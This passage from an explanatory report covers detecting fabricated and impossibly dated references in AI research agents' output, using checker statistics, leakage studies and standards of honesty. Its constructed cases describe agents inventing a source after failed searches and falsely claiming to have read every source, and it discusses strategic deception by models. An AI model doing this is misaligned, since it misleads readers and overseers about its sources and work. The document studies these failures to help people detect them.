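Treating every RefChecker flag as a fabrication would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Its acceptances are much more informative, because only one or two of the 470 references it accepted would be fabricated. A checker like this is useful for deciding which references no longer need attention.

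Fabrication may also be rarer than 5%. If 7 references in 1,000 were fabricated, about the rate at which Jeong's biomedical agents cited identifiers that led to no record, precision would fall to 1.3%. These numbers are only illustrative because the test was small and RefChecker's results depend so much on its settings. The test also counted real works with wrong details as problematic, so RefChecker's recall for wholly fabricated works could be different.

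A second check can help a great deal. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of fabricated references for each good one. Each independent check that flags a reference multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (recall / false positive rate)

The odds start at 50 to 950, or about 0.053. A flag from RefChecker multiplies them by 0.970/0.507, or 1.9, which is very little. A flag from CiteAudit, at its rates for references from manuscripts, multiplies them by 0.951/0.052, or about 18. The table shows what happens if people act only on references that both have flagged:

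| Check | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker alone | 48 | 482 | 9% |
| CiteAudit alone | 48 | 49 | 49% |
| Both, with independent errors | 46 | 25 | 65% |
| Both, if RefChecker repeats all of CiteAudit's false flags | 46 | 49 | 48% |

The quality of the second check matters more than having one. If two independent checkers were both as error-prone as RefChecker was in this test, requiring both to flag a citation would give a precision of only 16%. It would also miss four out of 50 fabrications instead of two.

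The last row of the table is the most worrying. Checkers search many of the same databases, so a real book missing from those databases will fail every time, and five failed searches may be no stronger evidence of fabrication than one. *Hallucination Detector* recommends searching several indexes because a fabrication that happens to match one is less likely to match the others. This helps catch fabrications, provided the checker doesn't accept a reference because of a single loose match, but it protects a genuine reference only if at least one of the indexes contains the work.

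A better second check would fail for different reasons, such as looking at a complete list of what the journal or conference published. *Testing Our Foundations* shows a reference to pages 974–980 of a 2023 conference's proceedings, but no paper in those proceedings starts on page 974. For Hallberg and Osei, the checker could open the contents of volume 14, issue 2 of the *Journal of Evidence Methods* and see what is on pages 201–219. If the list is complete and another article occupies those pages, the reference is wrong as written. If their article isn't anywhere else in the journal either, that is much stronger evidence of fabrication than any number of empty title searches.

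## Checking that the dates are possible

A date check tests whether the dates in a reference can all be true. It can catch mistakes that an existence check misses, because a reference to a real work can still have an impossible date. But many apparent contradictions disappear once someone finds an earlier version of the work.

### Four kinds of contradiction

A citation's dates can be impossible in at least four ways. The examples below assume that Hallberg and Osei's article is real after all and that the journal first posted it on 12 June 2023.

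| Contradiction | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| The source first became available after the citing document was complete | A report completed on 3 March 2023 cites the article |
| The stated year disagrees with another date in the reference | The reference gives the year as 2019 and the volume as 14, but volume 14 came out in 2023 |
| The source is older than the event it supposedly reports | A report cites the article for the error rate of automated reviews in 2025 |
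| The claimed access date is earlier than the page | The reference ends "accessed 4 January 2023", five months before the page went up |

Other parts of a reference besides the volume number also imply a date. An arXiv number contains one, a DOI leads to a record with a publication date, and the 12th edition of an annual conference took place in a particular year. The phantom article from Elsevier's template fails this kind of check because it is dated before the similarly named real journal began.

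The year in a reference can differ from the year in its arXiv number without being wrong. A reference with an arXiv number from June 2023 and the year 2024 probably describes the journal version of a paper that began as a preprint. A number from June 2023 with the year 2021 looks more suspicious, but authors sometimes post an article to arXiv years after a journal published it. Such a reference is impossible only if it presents the arXiv preprint itself as a work from 2021.

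A source that predates the event it is cited for is harder to detect. The source exists and its date is right, so the checker has to read the sentence that cites it as well as the reference. An article from 2023 can support a sentence about what people expected to happen in 2025, but not one about what did happen.

Access dates are hard to disprove. The Wayback Machine's dated copies, which Rao and colleagues used to identify stale links, can show that an access date is possible. A copy from 2 January 2023, for example, would show that the page existed in time for a visit on 4 January. But if the oldest copy is from August, the January date could still be right, because the page may have been online for months before it was first archived. A research agent's tool log is better evidence, because it records when the agent opened the page, if it ever did.

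### The rule, applied to three references

The most common test compares the source with the document that cites it. Let *a* be the earliest date on which any version of the source was available, *d* the date on which the document was complete, and *t* a tolerance. The rule is to flag the reference if

*a* > *d* + *t*

The tolerance allows for small errors, such as a page that gives only the month or a database that lists a paper a week late. Suppose that an agent completed a report on 10 June 2024 and that the tolerance is 30 days. The rule then flags anything that first became available after 10 July 2024. The three references here are all constructed:

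| Reference | Known dates | Earliest date (*a*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journal article on summaries of clinical trials | Journal issue, September 2024; online, 2 May 2024; preprint, 14 November 2023 | 14 November 2023 | Not flagged |
| A conference paper on dead links in policy reports | Conference website, 5 February 2025; no earlier version found | 5 February 2025 | Flagged |
| Hallberg and Osei, now once again an invention | Stated year, 2023; no record anywhere | 1 January 2023, going by the stated year | Not flagged |

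The journal article is a legitimate citation because its preprint was seven months old when the agent finished. A checker that looked only at the issue date would have flagged it.

The conference paper appeared 240 days after the report, so some date is wrong, but it may be the report's. If the reference gives the right title, authors and pages, the agent is very unlikely to have guessed them eight months in advance. Either the agent saw a draft, or somebody completed or revised the report after its stated date. The same reasoning showed that the backdated copy was backdated, since it cited sources from a year after its supposed publication. An agent may also print the wrong date on its report if nobody has told it the date, because a language model has no clock. It is therefore safer to take *d* from the tool log than from the title page.

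Hallberg and Osei's article passes because nothing is wrong with the year 2023 except that nobody wrote the article.

Often only the years are known. A cautious checker then assumes that the source appeared on the first day of its year and the document on the last day of its year, so a document from 2024 can cite any source from 2024 without being flagged. This misses impossible citations within a single year but avoids many false alarms.

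The checker needs a separate tolerance for stated years that differ from the database. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) counts a one-year difference as a minor error and anything larger as a major one. One year is a reasonable tolerance, but it isn't enough for a paper with a 2022 preprint and a 2024 journal version. The checker should therefore compare the stated year with the year of every known version before it reports an error.

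### Innocent explanations

Even in the ordinary literature, many citations appear to refer to work published later. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found 17,596,686 citation links in OpenAlex, 1.05% of the total, in which the cited work has a later publication year than the work citing it, and had to delete them before analysing the rest. If such links fell at random, about 41% of papers with 50 references would have at least one. The true share is probably lower, because a single wrong date can affect every reference in a paper, but a checker that only compared database years would still cast suspicion on many honest authors.

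If documents cited only older documents, citations could never form a loop, in which one paper cites a second that cites the first. But *Order in Innovation* (2023) points out that raw citation data always contain loops, because a document has a range of dates from its first submission to its final version. Two teams who know each other's work can therefore each cite the other's unpublished manuscript.

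Several ordinary habits of publishing have the same effect:

- A preprint may be available a year or two before the journal version, and a database may list only the journal version.
- Journals often post an article online months before they assign it to an issue.
- An issue can also come out before the date on its cover, so a reader in November may be holding the January issue.
- Authors cite work "in press", which a journal has accepted but not yet published, because a colleague sent them the manuscript.

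*Citing is earlier than Cited?* (2020), a short letter about papers cited before their publication dates, gives the example of a 1979 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that a pharmacology review cited in 1978. One of the letter's explanations is that authors see papers online before their official publication. That is a good explanation for recent papers but can't be right for this one, because journals weren't online in 1978. The review may have cited a manuscript. It's also possible that the article appeared well before its official date or the review well after its own.

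The date on a web page can mislead because owners revise their pages. A page published in 2019 and revised in 2024 may show only the later date, which makes an honest citation from 2022 look impossible. Another page may still show its original 2019 date but discuss an event from 2024. An arXiv paper can also contain material newer than its number suggests, because it keeps that number when the authors replace the text. The archived copy closest to the access date is the best guide to what the writer could have read.

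Finally, the database may be wrong, or the checker may have read the wrong part of the record. Crossref, for example, stores both the publication date and the date the publisher registered the DOI. Publishers have registered DOIs for articles that are decades old, so a program that confuses the two dates could date a 1955 article to after 2000.

All these explanations are easier to confirm than to rule out. A checker can look for a preprint, an early online version or an older archived copy, any of which would explain the date. If there is none, a human author may still have seen an unpublished manuscript. That is much less plausible for an agent, which has no colleagues to send it one, unless the user supplied the file, which the log would also show.

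### Checkers that call new papers impossible

The date check can also fail because the checker is using the wrong current date. A language model with an old knowledge cutoff was not trained on recent papers and may treat their publication year as being in the future.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a test set of 2,526 references for comparing citation checkers. It contains 14 types of error, including future dates made by moving the year five years ahead. Most of the language models tested caught nearly all errors in the easiest group, which includes future dates, but a year such as 2030 is easy to spot.

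The models had much more trouble recognizing genuine papers when they were recent. Most of the genuine references in the main test set were from 2021 to 2023, and Kim and colleagues also tried 300 from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the main development set and 75.9% of the newer ones. Eight of the 12 models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer references.

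These figures include all false alarms, not only those based on dates. Kim and colleagues describe the pattern as flagging everything unfamiliar. The prompt may have contributed, since it includes a question about whether the year makes sense but not the current year.

The two models with the latest cutoffs did far better. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.3% of the newer references and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%, about the same as their rates for older papers in tests run at the same time. They may be better at allowing for papers published after their cutoffs, but some of those papers may also have been in their training data, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Models released since then have later cutoffs, but an agent may cite a paper from last week, which won't be in any model's training data.

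Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced the false alarms, mostly because the model then gave no verdict. That is the right response to a paper published after that date, and an existence check would record the result as "undecided". Searching doesn't always help, because databases are also slow to add new papers.

An ordinary program can check the date without a language model by comparing the stated year with the computer's clock. One of the simple checks in *HALLMARK* does this and also flags any year before 1900. That limit suits a collection of machine learning papers but would reject a correct reference to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Kim and colleagues advise anyone checking older literature to relax or drop the limit.

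### Impossible answers from models that can compare dates

Language models can produce an impossible order of events even when they can recognise one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with US Supreme Court decisions. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that judges should no longer follow it, so a decision can only overrule an earlier one.

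They took 236 pairs of cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each of five models the full text of the later opinion and asked three kinds of question. An open question asked which case or cases the decision had overruled. A direct question named both cases and asked whether the later had overruled the earlier, which was always true. A reversed question asked whether the earlier had overruled the later, which was always false. The models could also answer "unknown" to the direct and reversed questions.

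| Model | Open question: named every overruled case | Direct question: answered "true" | Reversed question: answered "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.19% | 75.42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.31% | 42.37% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.47% | 6.36% | 62.71% |
| Qwen3 | 2.12% | 1.27% | 97.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.85% | 11.86% | 91.95% |

On the open question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to say which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled. The answer is *Crain v. United States* (1896), but the model gave *Miles v. Graham* (1925), which was decided 11 years after *Garland*. *Miles v. Graham* is a real case, so checking that it exists wouldn't have caught the error, but comparing the dates would have.

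The same model rejected 91.95% of the reversed statements, so it could usually tell that an earlier case hadn't overruled a later one when both appeared in the same question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a basic grasp of chronology but don't always apply it during long, open-ended tasks.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues print only the one impossible answer and don't count the others. The reversed questions are also an imperfect test of chronology. Because the right answer was always "false", a model that favoured that answer would score well without comparing any dates. That bias doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, since the model answered "false" to only 5 of the 236 true statements but to all 236 reversed ones. But the opinion also states which case overruled which, so a model could reject the reversed statement by reading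 the text and ignoring the years.

An agent writing a long report is in much the same position as a model answering the open question. It has to choose sources, draft sentences and fill in details, and nothing prompts it to compare years. A separate check of the finished reference list is therefore worthwhile, even if the same model does it. A model that rejects an impossible date when asked about it may not have noticed the problem while writing.

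### Real sources from after an imposed limit

Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer as though it were an earlier date. For example, they may ask what it would have predicted on 1 January 2022, so that they can test its forecasts without waiting to see what happens. If the answer cites a real paper from 2023, it uses information from after that date, a problem usually called leakage.

Leakage differs from fabrication because the paper exists, the stated date is right, and the model is really answering in 2026, so it could have read the paper. The citation seems temporally impossible only if someone mistakes the pretended date for the real one. A checker should therefore use the real completion date in the date rule and record leakage separately by comparing *a* with the imposed limit.

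*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage on four tasks, one of which closely resembles writing a reference list. The model receives a field of computer science and a date limit, such as 1 July 2014, and must list notable papers from that year. A program discards any title that a web search can't find, then looks up the date each remaining paper first became accessible. A paper counts as leaked if that date is on or after the limit. Discarding the unfound titles first keeps fabricated papers out of the leakage rate.

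The published results cover three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leakage ranged from 38.54% to 86.05%, depending on the model and the prompt. These percentages are probably the share of lists with at least one late paper, although the task description defines leakage as a share of papers. Every published figure matches a fraction with a denominator of at most 98, the number of prompts. With five or six papers per list and independent errors, a rate of 80% would mean that about one paper in four came too late.

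The task also leaves room for mistakes. In the sample prompt, the date is 1 July 2014 and the request is for papers published "in 2014". A model that can recall the year of a famous paper but not the month could easily include one published that autumn.

Other results in *ExAnte* support this explanation. Liu and colleagues first confirmed that GPT-4o knew the exact dates of a set of events, then asked for those dates under a time limit. GPT-4o gave the date 67.3% of the time when the limit was a week before the event, and 12.1% when it was a year before. Asking models to check their own lists of papers cut leakage from 66% to 40% for Claude and from 78% to 39% for Gemini, but hardly changed GPT-4o's rate.

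Newer models still leak. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, put similar questions about events to three more recent models, with limits 1, 14 and 30 days before the event:

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.60% | 13.11% | 7.19% | 22.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.00% | 11.48% | 5.23% | 20.50% |
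| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.00% | 41.80% | 40.52% | 42.00% |

The instruction "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to the phrasing and don't check each fact against the date.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on critiques explaining which facts in an answer came after the limit. Its leakage on the event questions fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, though a model could score 0% by refusing every question. On a second task, writing facts about a Wikipedia topic, leakage fell less, from 21.82% to 14.04%, but accuracy rose, so the model hadn't simply stopped answering. Training on critiques that covered only whether the facts were true left leakage on that task at 22.01%, so the model evidently needed to learn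 that a true fact can still violate the date limit.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that leakage can occur even when a model knows an event's year. They chose 900 historical events that the model Llama 3.3 could date to the right year. For each event, they told the model that its knowledge ended in or before that year and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The correct answer was "No". With a basic instruction, the model answered correctly 72.0% of the time. When it first had to restate the limit and recall a relevant fact with its date, the success rate rose to 89.5%.

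A model that leaks in that test gives a true answer, because the answer scored as correct is literally false. The model has failed to follow an instruction, which can ruin a forecasting test, but the leak doesn't suggest that it made anything up. Leakage would bear on honesty if the agent also assured the reader that it had used no later information.

### How much a date check finds

There appears to be no published count of impossible dates in research agents' reports. The closest study is by Mobini and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 papers from 1999 to 2021, including the year, and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They did this once with low reasoning effort and once with high, and classified the resulting 39,986 references by whether the stated year was later than the original paper's. They plot the distribution of years but don't say how many references were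 later, though anyone could count them from the released data.

Even that total wouldn't be a count of impossible citations. GPT-5.5 had no search tools, so it wasn't working as a research agent, and the prompt didn't ask for references older than the paper. It wrote the lists in 2026, so it could suggest a 2015 study to readers of a 2010 paper.

The study does suggest that models seldom think about dates unless prompted. An AI judge searched GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning for signs that it had checked whether a reference was too recent. At low effort, the judge found none in 96.3% of runs. Such signs were more common at high effort, and one summary included the point that sources from after 2000 couldn't have appeared in a paper from that year. Mobini and colleagues didn't test whether runs with these signs contained fewer late references. The summaries are also incomplete, so they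 may omit checks that took place.

The limited evidence available suggests that fabricated references rarely have impossible dates. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 fabricated or faulty references from earlier audits by type of error. Forty were completely invented but realistic, and none were classified as having a future date. Fifteen had several faults and were classified only by the one that was hardest to detect, so a few of those could also have had future dates. The future-date category also doesn't cover other impossible dates, such as a year that contradicts a volume number. In the much larger *Lancet* audit, according to CIDRAP, the fabricated references had plausible publication dates.

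This is to be expected from a model that imitates ordinary references, since nearly all of those have possible dates. A recent year may be a better warning sign than an impossible one, because Xu and colleagues found that invalid references became more common as the stated year got later.

Deliberate manipulation can pass a date check just as easily. Besançon and colleagues compared the dates of the sneaked references in journal metadata and found that every citing record was newer than the record it cited, so a date check would have flagged none of them. The most common gap was six days, and the median was 73 days.

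Suppose that 100 of 10,000 references are fabricated and that 5 of those have impossible dates. If a checker compares only database years, and 1.05% of the genuine references have dates that look impossible, as in OpenAlex, it will raise about 104 false alarms along with the 5 true ones. Its precision is then about 5%. If a search for earlier versions clears 95% of the false alarms, about 5 remain and precision rises to about 50%. With complete and accurate dates, such as those in a good tool log, there should be almost no false alarms.

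Better dates don't improve recall, which is 5% in every version of the example. The check takes very little effort, and if a search for earlier versions doesn't resolve a contradiction, something in the reference or the document must be wrong. But a reference that passes is hardly more trustworthy, because the share of fabrications is 1% among all references and about 0.95% among those that pass.

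## When a false reference counts as dishonest

Checking whether a reference exists or its date is possible can show that the reference is wrong, but not that its writer was dishonest. That depends on what the writer knew and on what counts as dishonesty. Philosophers, AI researchers and research institutions have offered at least four standards, and the same reference can count as dishonest under one but not another.

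### Four false references

Four constructed cases help show where the standards conflict. All concern the article by Hallberg and Osei, which is real in two cases and invented in the other two.

- The wrong year: The article exists, and a research agent opens it. The agent's notes leave out the year, so it fills in 2021 from memory. The right year is 2023.
- The chatbot's invention: Nobody wrote the article. A user asks a model with no search tool for a source on citation errors, and the model produces the complete reference.
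- The empty search: Nobody wrote the article. An agent wants a source for the claim that automated reviews miscite one source in nine. It runs four searches, finds nothing relevant, and writes the reference anyway. The failed searches are still in the text that the model has before it as it writes.
- The unopened paper: The article exists, every detail of the reference is right, and the article supports the sentence. But the agent saw only the publisher's record in a list of search results, and its report includes the statement "I read every source in full".

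In the last case, the only false statement in the agent's report is its added claim about reading. A citation by itself implies only that the writer found the work or a trustworthy record of it, and this agent did.

### Lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take their definition of lying from the philosopher James Mahon. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will accept it as true. If B is a model's belief and S is its statement, the model lies when

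S ≠ B, and it intends the receiver to believe S

This formula doesn't include whether the statement is true. A model that faithfully reports a false belief is inaccurate but honest, while one that tries to deceive and happens to say something true has still lied.

People still argue about whether language models believe anything, so Ren and colleagues test whether a model's answers are consistent. They treat its answer to a neutral question, asked when nothing pushes it to lie, as its belief if its answers to related questions agree. They ask three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

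The wrong year isn't a lie if the agent believed 2021 was correct. If the same agent answers "2023" whenever someone asks it neutrally, its statement doesn't match its belief (S ≠ B), but the error is still a lie only if the agent intended to mislead. MASK doesn't test for intent case by case. Its prompts pressure a model to mislead somebody, so the intent is part of the scenario. Applying S ≠ B alone to ordinary reference lists, where nobody has pressured the agent to lie, would count slips as lies.

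The chatbot's invented reference probably isn't a lie either. If the model has no settled view on whether the article exists, the reference doesn't contradict anything it believes. That reasoning seems fair for one reference but much less fair for a hundred. The MASK honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so a model that invented 100 references, with no consistent belief about any of them, would score 100%. Ren and colleagues report the "no belief" cases separately, and for citations they would deserve at least as much attention as the score.

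In the empty-search case, whether the reference counts as dishonest depends on which claim one tests. The agent may have no belief about whether the article exists, since four failed searches don't prove that it doesn't. But the agent also claimed to have found the article. If it says, when asked neutrally, that it found no such article, then that claim contradicts its belief, and one only has to show intent.

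Citing the unopened paper could be the clearest lie of the four, if the agent's answers show that it believes it didn't open the page. No citation checker would flag the reference, because every detail in it is correct.

### Deception judged by its effect

A second standard concerns the reader rather than the writer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the CiteAudit team) defines deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or sustain false beliefs in the people who receive them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues take this definition from Park and others (2024) and favor it because it doesn't require deciding whether machines have minds.

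All four cases leave the reader with some false belief, so whether they meet the definition depends largely on the word "systematically". One wrong year isn't systematic. An agent that got the year wrong in a third of its references would meet the definition, but so would a fuel gauge stuck on full, which isn't dishonest.

Shi and colleagues split deception into two kinds, which are the ends of a scale. Their example is a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may have no good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen the negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The first two cases are behavioural deception, in which the misleading output is a side effect of training. The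 last is strategic deception, in which the system selects the output because it misleads.

Shi and colleagues treat a fabricated citation as a typical case of behavioural deception. To call it strategic, they would want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance that objective, and chose the output for that reason. By itself, the log of the empty search shows only that the agent had found nothing, which is compatible with a model that fills in references out of habit. A line in the agent's working notes such as "the user wants twenty sources, so add a plausible one" would be much better evidence. Whether the deception counts as strategic therefore depends on the best-supported explanation of why the agent produced the citation, which the output alone can't establish.

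Their scheme also has a category for claims about where information came from. A writer can mislead about this by giving a false reference, leaving out the fact that a passage came from a model's memory, or citing a real source out of context. All 50 benchmarks in the survey include some kind of fabrication, but only 18% test omission, and few deal with sources at all.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also define deception without referring to intent, but they require more than a misled reader. They borrow their definition from research on animal behaviour, where intent is similarly in doubt. A model's output is deceptive if it contradicts a truth available in the model's training data or context, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would help the model achieve what its instructions ask for. In their experiments, a model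 might choose option A in a two-player game and then tell the other player, "I've decided to choose B." In one comparison, the other player has already moved, so a false message gains nothing. If a model misreports its choice more often when doing so could help, ordinary error is a poor explanation.

This definition sorts the four cases rather well:

- The year was on the page the agent opened, but getting it wrong doesn't help the agent finish its task, so the wrong year is only an error.
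- The chatbot had no record showing that the article was missing, so its invention is a hallucination.
- In the empty search, the agent's context showed that it had found nothing, and a reference makes the report look complete. That counts as deception.
- So does the unopened paper, because readers will trust a report more if they think the agent read everything.

A fabricated reference nearly always makes a report look better, so that benefit is little evidence of dishonesty unless researchers vary it, as Taylor and Bergen did in their games. Naboulsi's request for at least two citations is a weaker test, because the models may only have been obeying it.

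### Indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

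We can test for something close to indifference by asking whether the writer would have written anything different if the facts had been different. The chatbot with no search tool would probably have written much the same reference if an obscure article by Hallberg and Osei had existed, so it was indifferent in this sense. The agent that got the year wrong had opened the article and copied nearly everything else from it, so what it wrote depended heavily on the facts.

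The case of the empty search is mixed. The agent would presumably have cited a suitable article if it had found one, so the search affected which reference went into the report but not whether there would be one. The case of the unopened paper depends largely on whether "I read every source in full" is a stock phrase. An agent that ends every report with that sentence, whatever its log contains, is indifferent to whether the sentence is true, even in reports where it is.

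This standard is useful and fairly easy to measure as a description of how an agent works, but it is shakier as an accusation. Indifference to the truth doesn't seem to be enough for blame, since a random number generator is indifferent too. People are to blame for not caring because they could have cared, and it isn't obvious that this is true of a model.

### Recklessness, carelessness and honest error

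The most established standard comes from research misconduct rules. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains the definitions that apply to research funded by the US Public Health Service. People act intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they conduct or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

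Because the risk must be "known," it isn't enough to show that a careful person would have checked. The researcher must have known of the risk in the particular circumstances. Failing to take reasonable care without knowing of the risk is negligence, which the federal rule doesn't treat as misconduct. The rule also excludes honest error but doesn't define it. HHS proposed a definition but dropped it after several commenters argued that it made nothing clearer, according to the department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024).

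If the same rule applied to AI systems, the wrong year would be honest error, or carelessness at worst. The chatbot's invented reference is harder to classify. Many models can explain that language models make up references, so in a sense they know of the risk. But a model can know this without recognising that a particular reference might be false, and a model that never makes that connection seems closer to careless than reckless.

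Four failed searches are about as specific a warning as a writer can get. An agent that ignores them is at least reckless, and if it also believes it found nothing, it acts knowingly. The Office of Research Integrity doesn't allow both findings at once, since a person who knew that a claim was false wasn't merely taking a risk. The same distinction applies when an agent claims to have read a paper it never opened. It acts knowingly if it is aware that it didn't open the page, and recklessly if it has lost track and claims to have read everything without checking.

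| Case | Lying | Deception by effect | Indifference to truth | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong year | No | Only if such errors are systematic | No | No |
| The chatbot's invention | Probably not, for lack of a belief | Yes, behavioural | Yes | Doubtful |
| The empty search | Yes, if it takes itself to have found nothing and means to be believed | Yes, perhaps strategic | In part | At least |
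| The unopened paper | Yes, if it takes itself not to have opened the page and means to be believed | Yes, perhaps strategic | Yes, if the claim is a stock phrase | At least |

The deception column assumes that the agent regularly does what each case describes. Every standard treats the reference with the wrong year more leniently than the one given after an empty search, even though both are false. The standards disagree most about the reference invented by a chatbot, which is also the case researchers have studied most.

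### The argument that fabrication is dishonest

The argument for calling an agent's fabricated reference dishonest has three premises:

1. A reference implies that the writer found the source.
2. The agent has access to whether it found one.
3. The agent gives the reference regardless.

If all three are true, the agent has told its reader something that it was in a position to know was false.

The first premise is fairly safe for research agents. A reader who sees a list headed "Sources" from a product sold as a web researcher will assume that the product found them. The premise is much weaker for a chatbot. A user who knows that the model can't search and asks it to recall papers on a topic has no reason to think it looked anything up. That user may still believe that the papers exist, but this is a different claim from the model having found them.

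The second premise fails more often than the existence of a log would suggest, because the model that writes the report may never see the log. Some agents shorten or discard old search results during a long run to save space. Where separate components search and write, as in the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, the notes passed to the writing component can contain an invention that looks like any other finding. Before saying what the agent had access to, an investigator therefore has to recover the exact text that the model was given when it wrote the reference.

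Even when everything it has read is still in its context, the agent has to notice that a reference has no source. Suppose it has opened 39 pages and is writing a list of 40 references. Nothing in its context states that it never found Hallberg and Osei, so it would have to compare the list with the pages, and nothing may prompt it to do so. The four failed searches make the missing source much easier to notice, so a reference given after them is a stronger case for dishonesty than an unsourced reference in the middle of a long list.

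The word "regardless" in the third premise is ambiguous, and the log looks the same under either meaning. It can mean that the agent gave the reference despite knowing that it had found nothing, which would satisfy the belief condition for lying, or that the agent gave the reference without taking the search into account, which is indifference.

The conclusion still needs one more step, because someone can be in a position to know something without knowing it. A shopper who misremembers a price with the receipt in his pocket isn't lying. Whether he is at fault depends on whether he had reason to doubt his memory and how much the answer mattered. So the argument works for an agent that had the failed searches in view and can report, when asked, that they failed. It fails at the first or second premise for a chatbot with no search tool.

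### The case for plain error

Someone can grant that a fabricated reference is false and harmful and still deny that it is dishonest. On this view, a model has no beliefs and no wish to be believed. It continues text, and once it has begun a reference, the most likely continuation fills in every field, because references have no usual way to mark a page range as unknown. The result looks like a lie because people read it as testimony, but the same process also produces the correct references.

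This is the best available explanation for the chatbot's invention unless further evidence turns up. It works less well for the empty search, because although the format determines what a reference looks like once an agent starts writing one, the agent could have left the claim unsourced, cut it, or told the reader that it found nothing. Naboulsi's models cited far less when the prompt discouraged guessing, so at least those models could leave citations out.

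In an agent's defense, it may well fabricate references because training rewards a full list of sources, which makes it unlikely to leave a gap where it has no source. This explanation clears the agent of conscious intent, which nobody has shown anyway, but making up sources because a full list is rewarded still comes close to what Taylor and Bergen would call deception.

The objection that models lack beliefs is also weaker than it seems. Ren and colleagues only need a model to give one answer consistently when nothing is at stake and another when something is, which doesn't require beliefs in the human sense. If a model does this, the pattern needs an explanation, whatever we call it.

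Part of the dispute is about terminology. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, objects to the word "hallucination". Emsley, who edits the journal, had asked ChatGPT which brain regions to examine in a study of antipsychotic treatment. It unexpectedly suggested the thalamus and gave five supporting references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and three of the other four could not be traced. The DOIs led to unrelated papers. When Emsley told the chatbot to check one of the references, it apologised and gave a "correct" version that was also wrong, as was its third attempt.

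Emsley has a point about the word "hallucination", since it means a false perception and a chatbot asked for references isn't perceiving anything. The editorial prefers "fabrications and falsifications" and quotes the Office of Research Integrity's definitions. Those don't quite fit either, because they concern data and results, and a reference is usually neither. Emsley also offers "confabulation" for anyone who assumes there was no malice. In people, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false details and no intent to deceive. That describes the chatbot's invention very well, but not the empty search, in which the agent had more than its memory to rely on.

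The repeated apologies don't help much in choosing between the words, because a liar who has been caught might apologise and lie again, and a model that writes likely text would also apologise and then produce another likely reference. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of false health information, sensibly uses "fabrication" for any source that doesn't exist and adds that the word implies no human-like intent in the model. Somebody who deliberately presents the fabricated source as genuine is a separate matter.

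### How institutions assign blame without proving intent

Universities, archives and conferences can't observe intent directly either, but they have found several ways to act on false references without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

Under the US rule, a finding of misconduct requires proof that, more likely than not, someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Including recklessness allows a committee to find misconduct without evidence of a plan, but Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, know of only a few findings based on recklessness alone.

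Committees infer a person's state of mind from what the person left behind. The Office of Research Integrity suggests examining emails, hard drives and successive versions of a manuscript. Its signs of intent include falsifications that all support the same hypothesis, a motive such as answering a referee, or a pattern too extensive to be an accident. For honest error, the Office's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends asking whether the problem happened once or repeatedly, whether a researcher could easily have made such a mistake, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it. It also mentions respondents who readily admit a mistake but don't try to explain how it happened, which is how Emsley's chatbot behaved.

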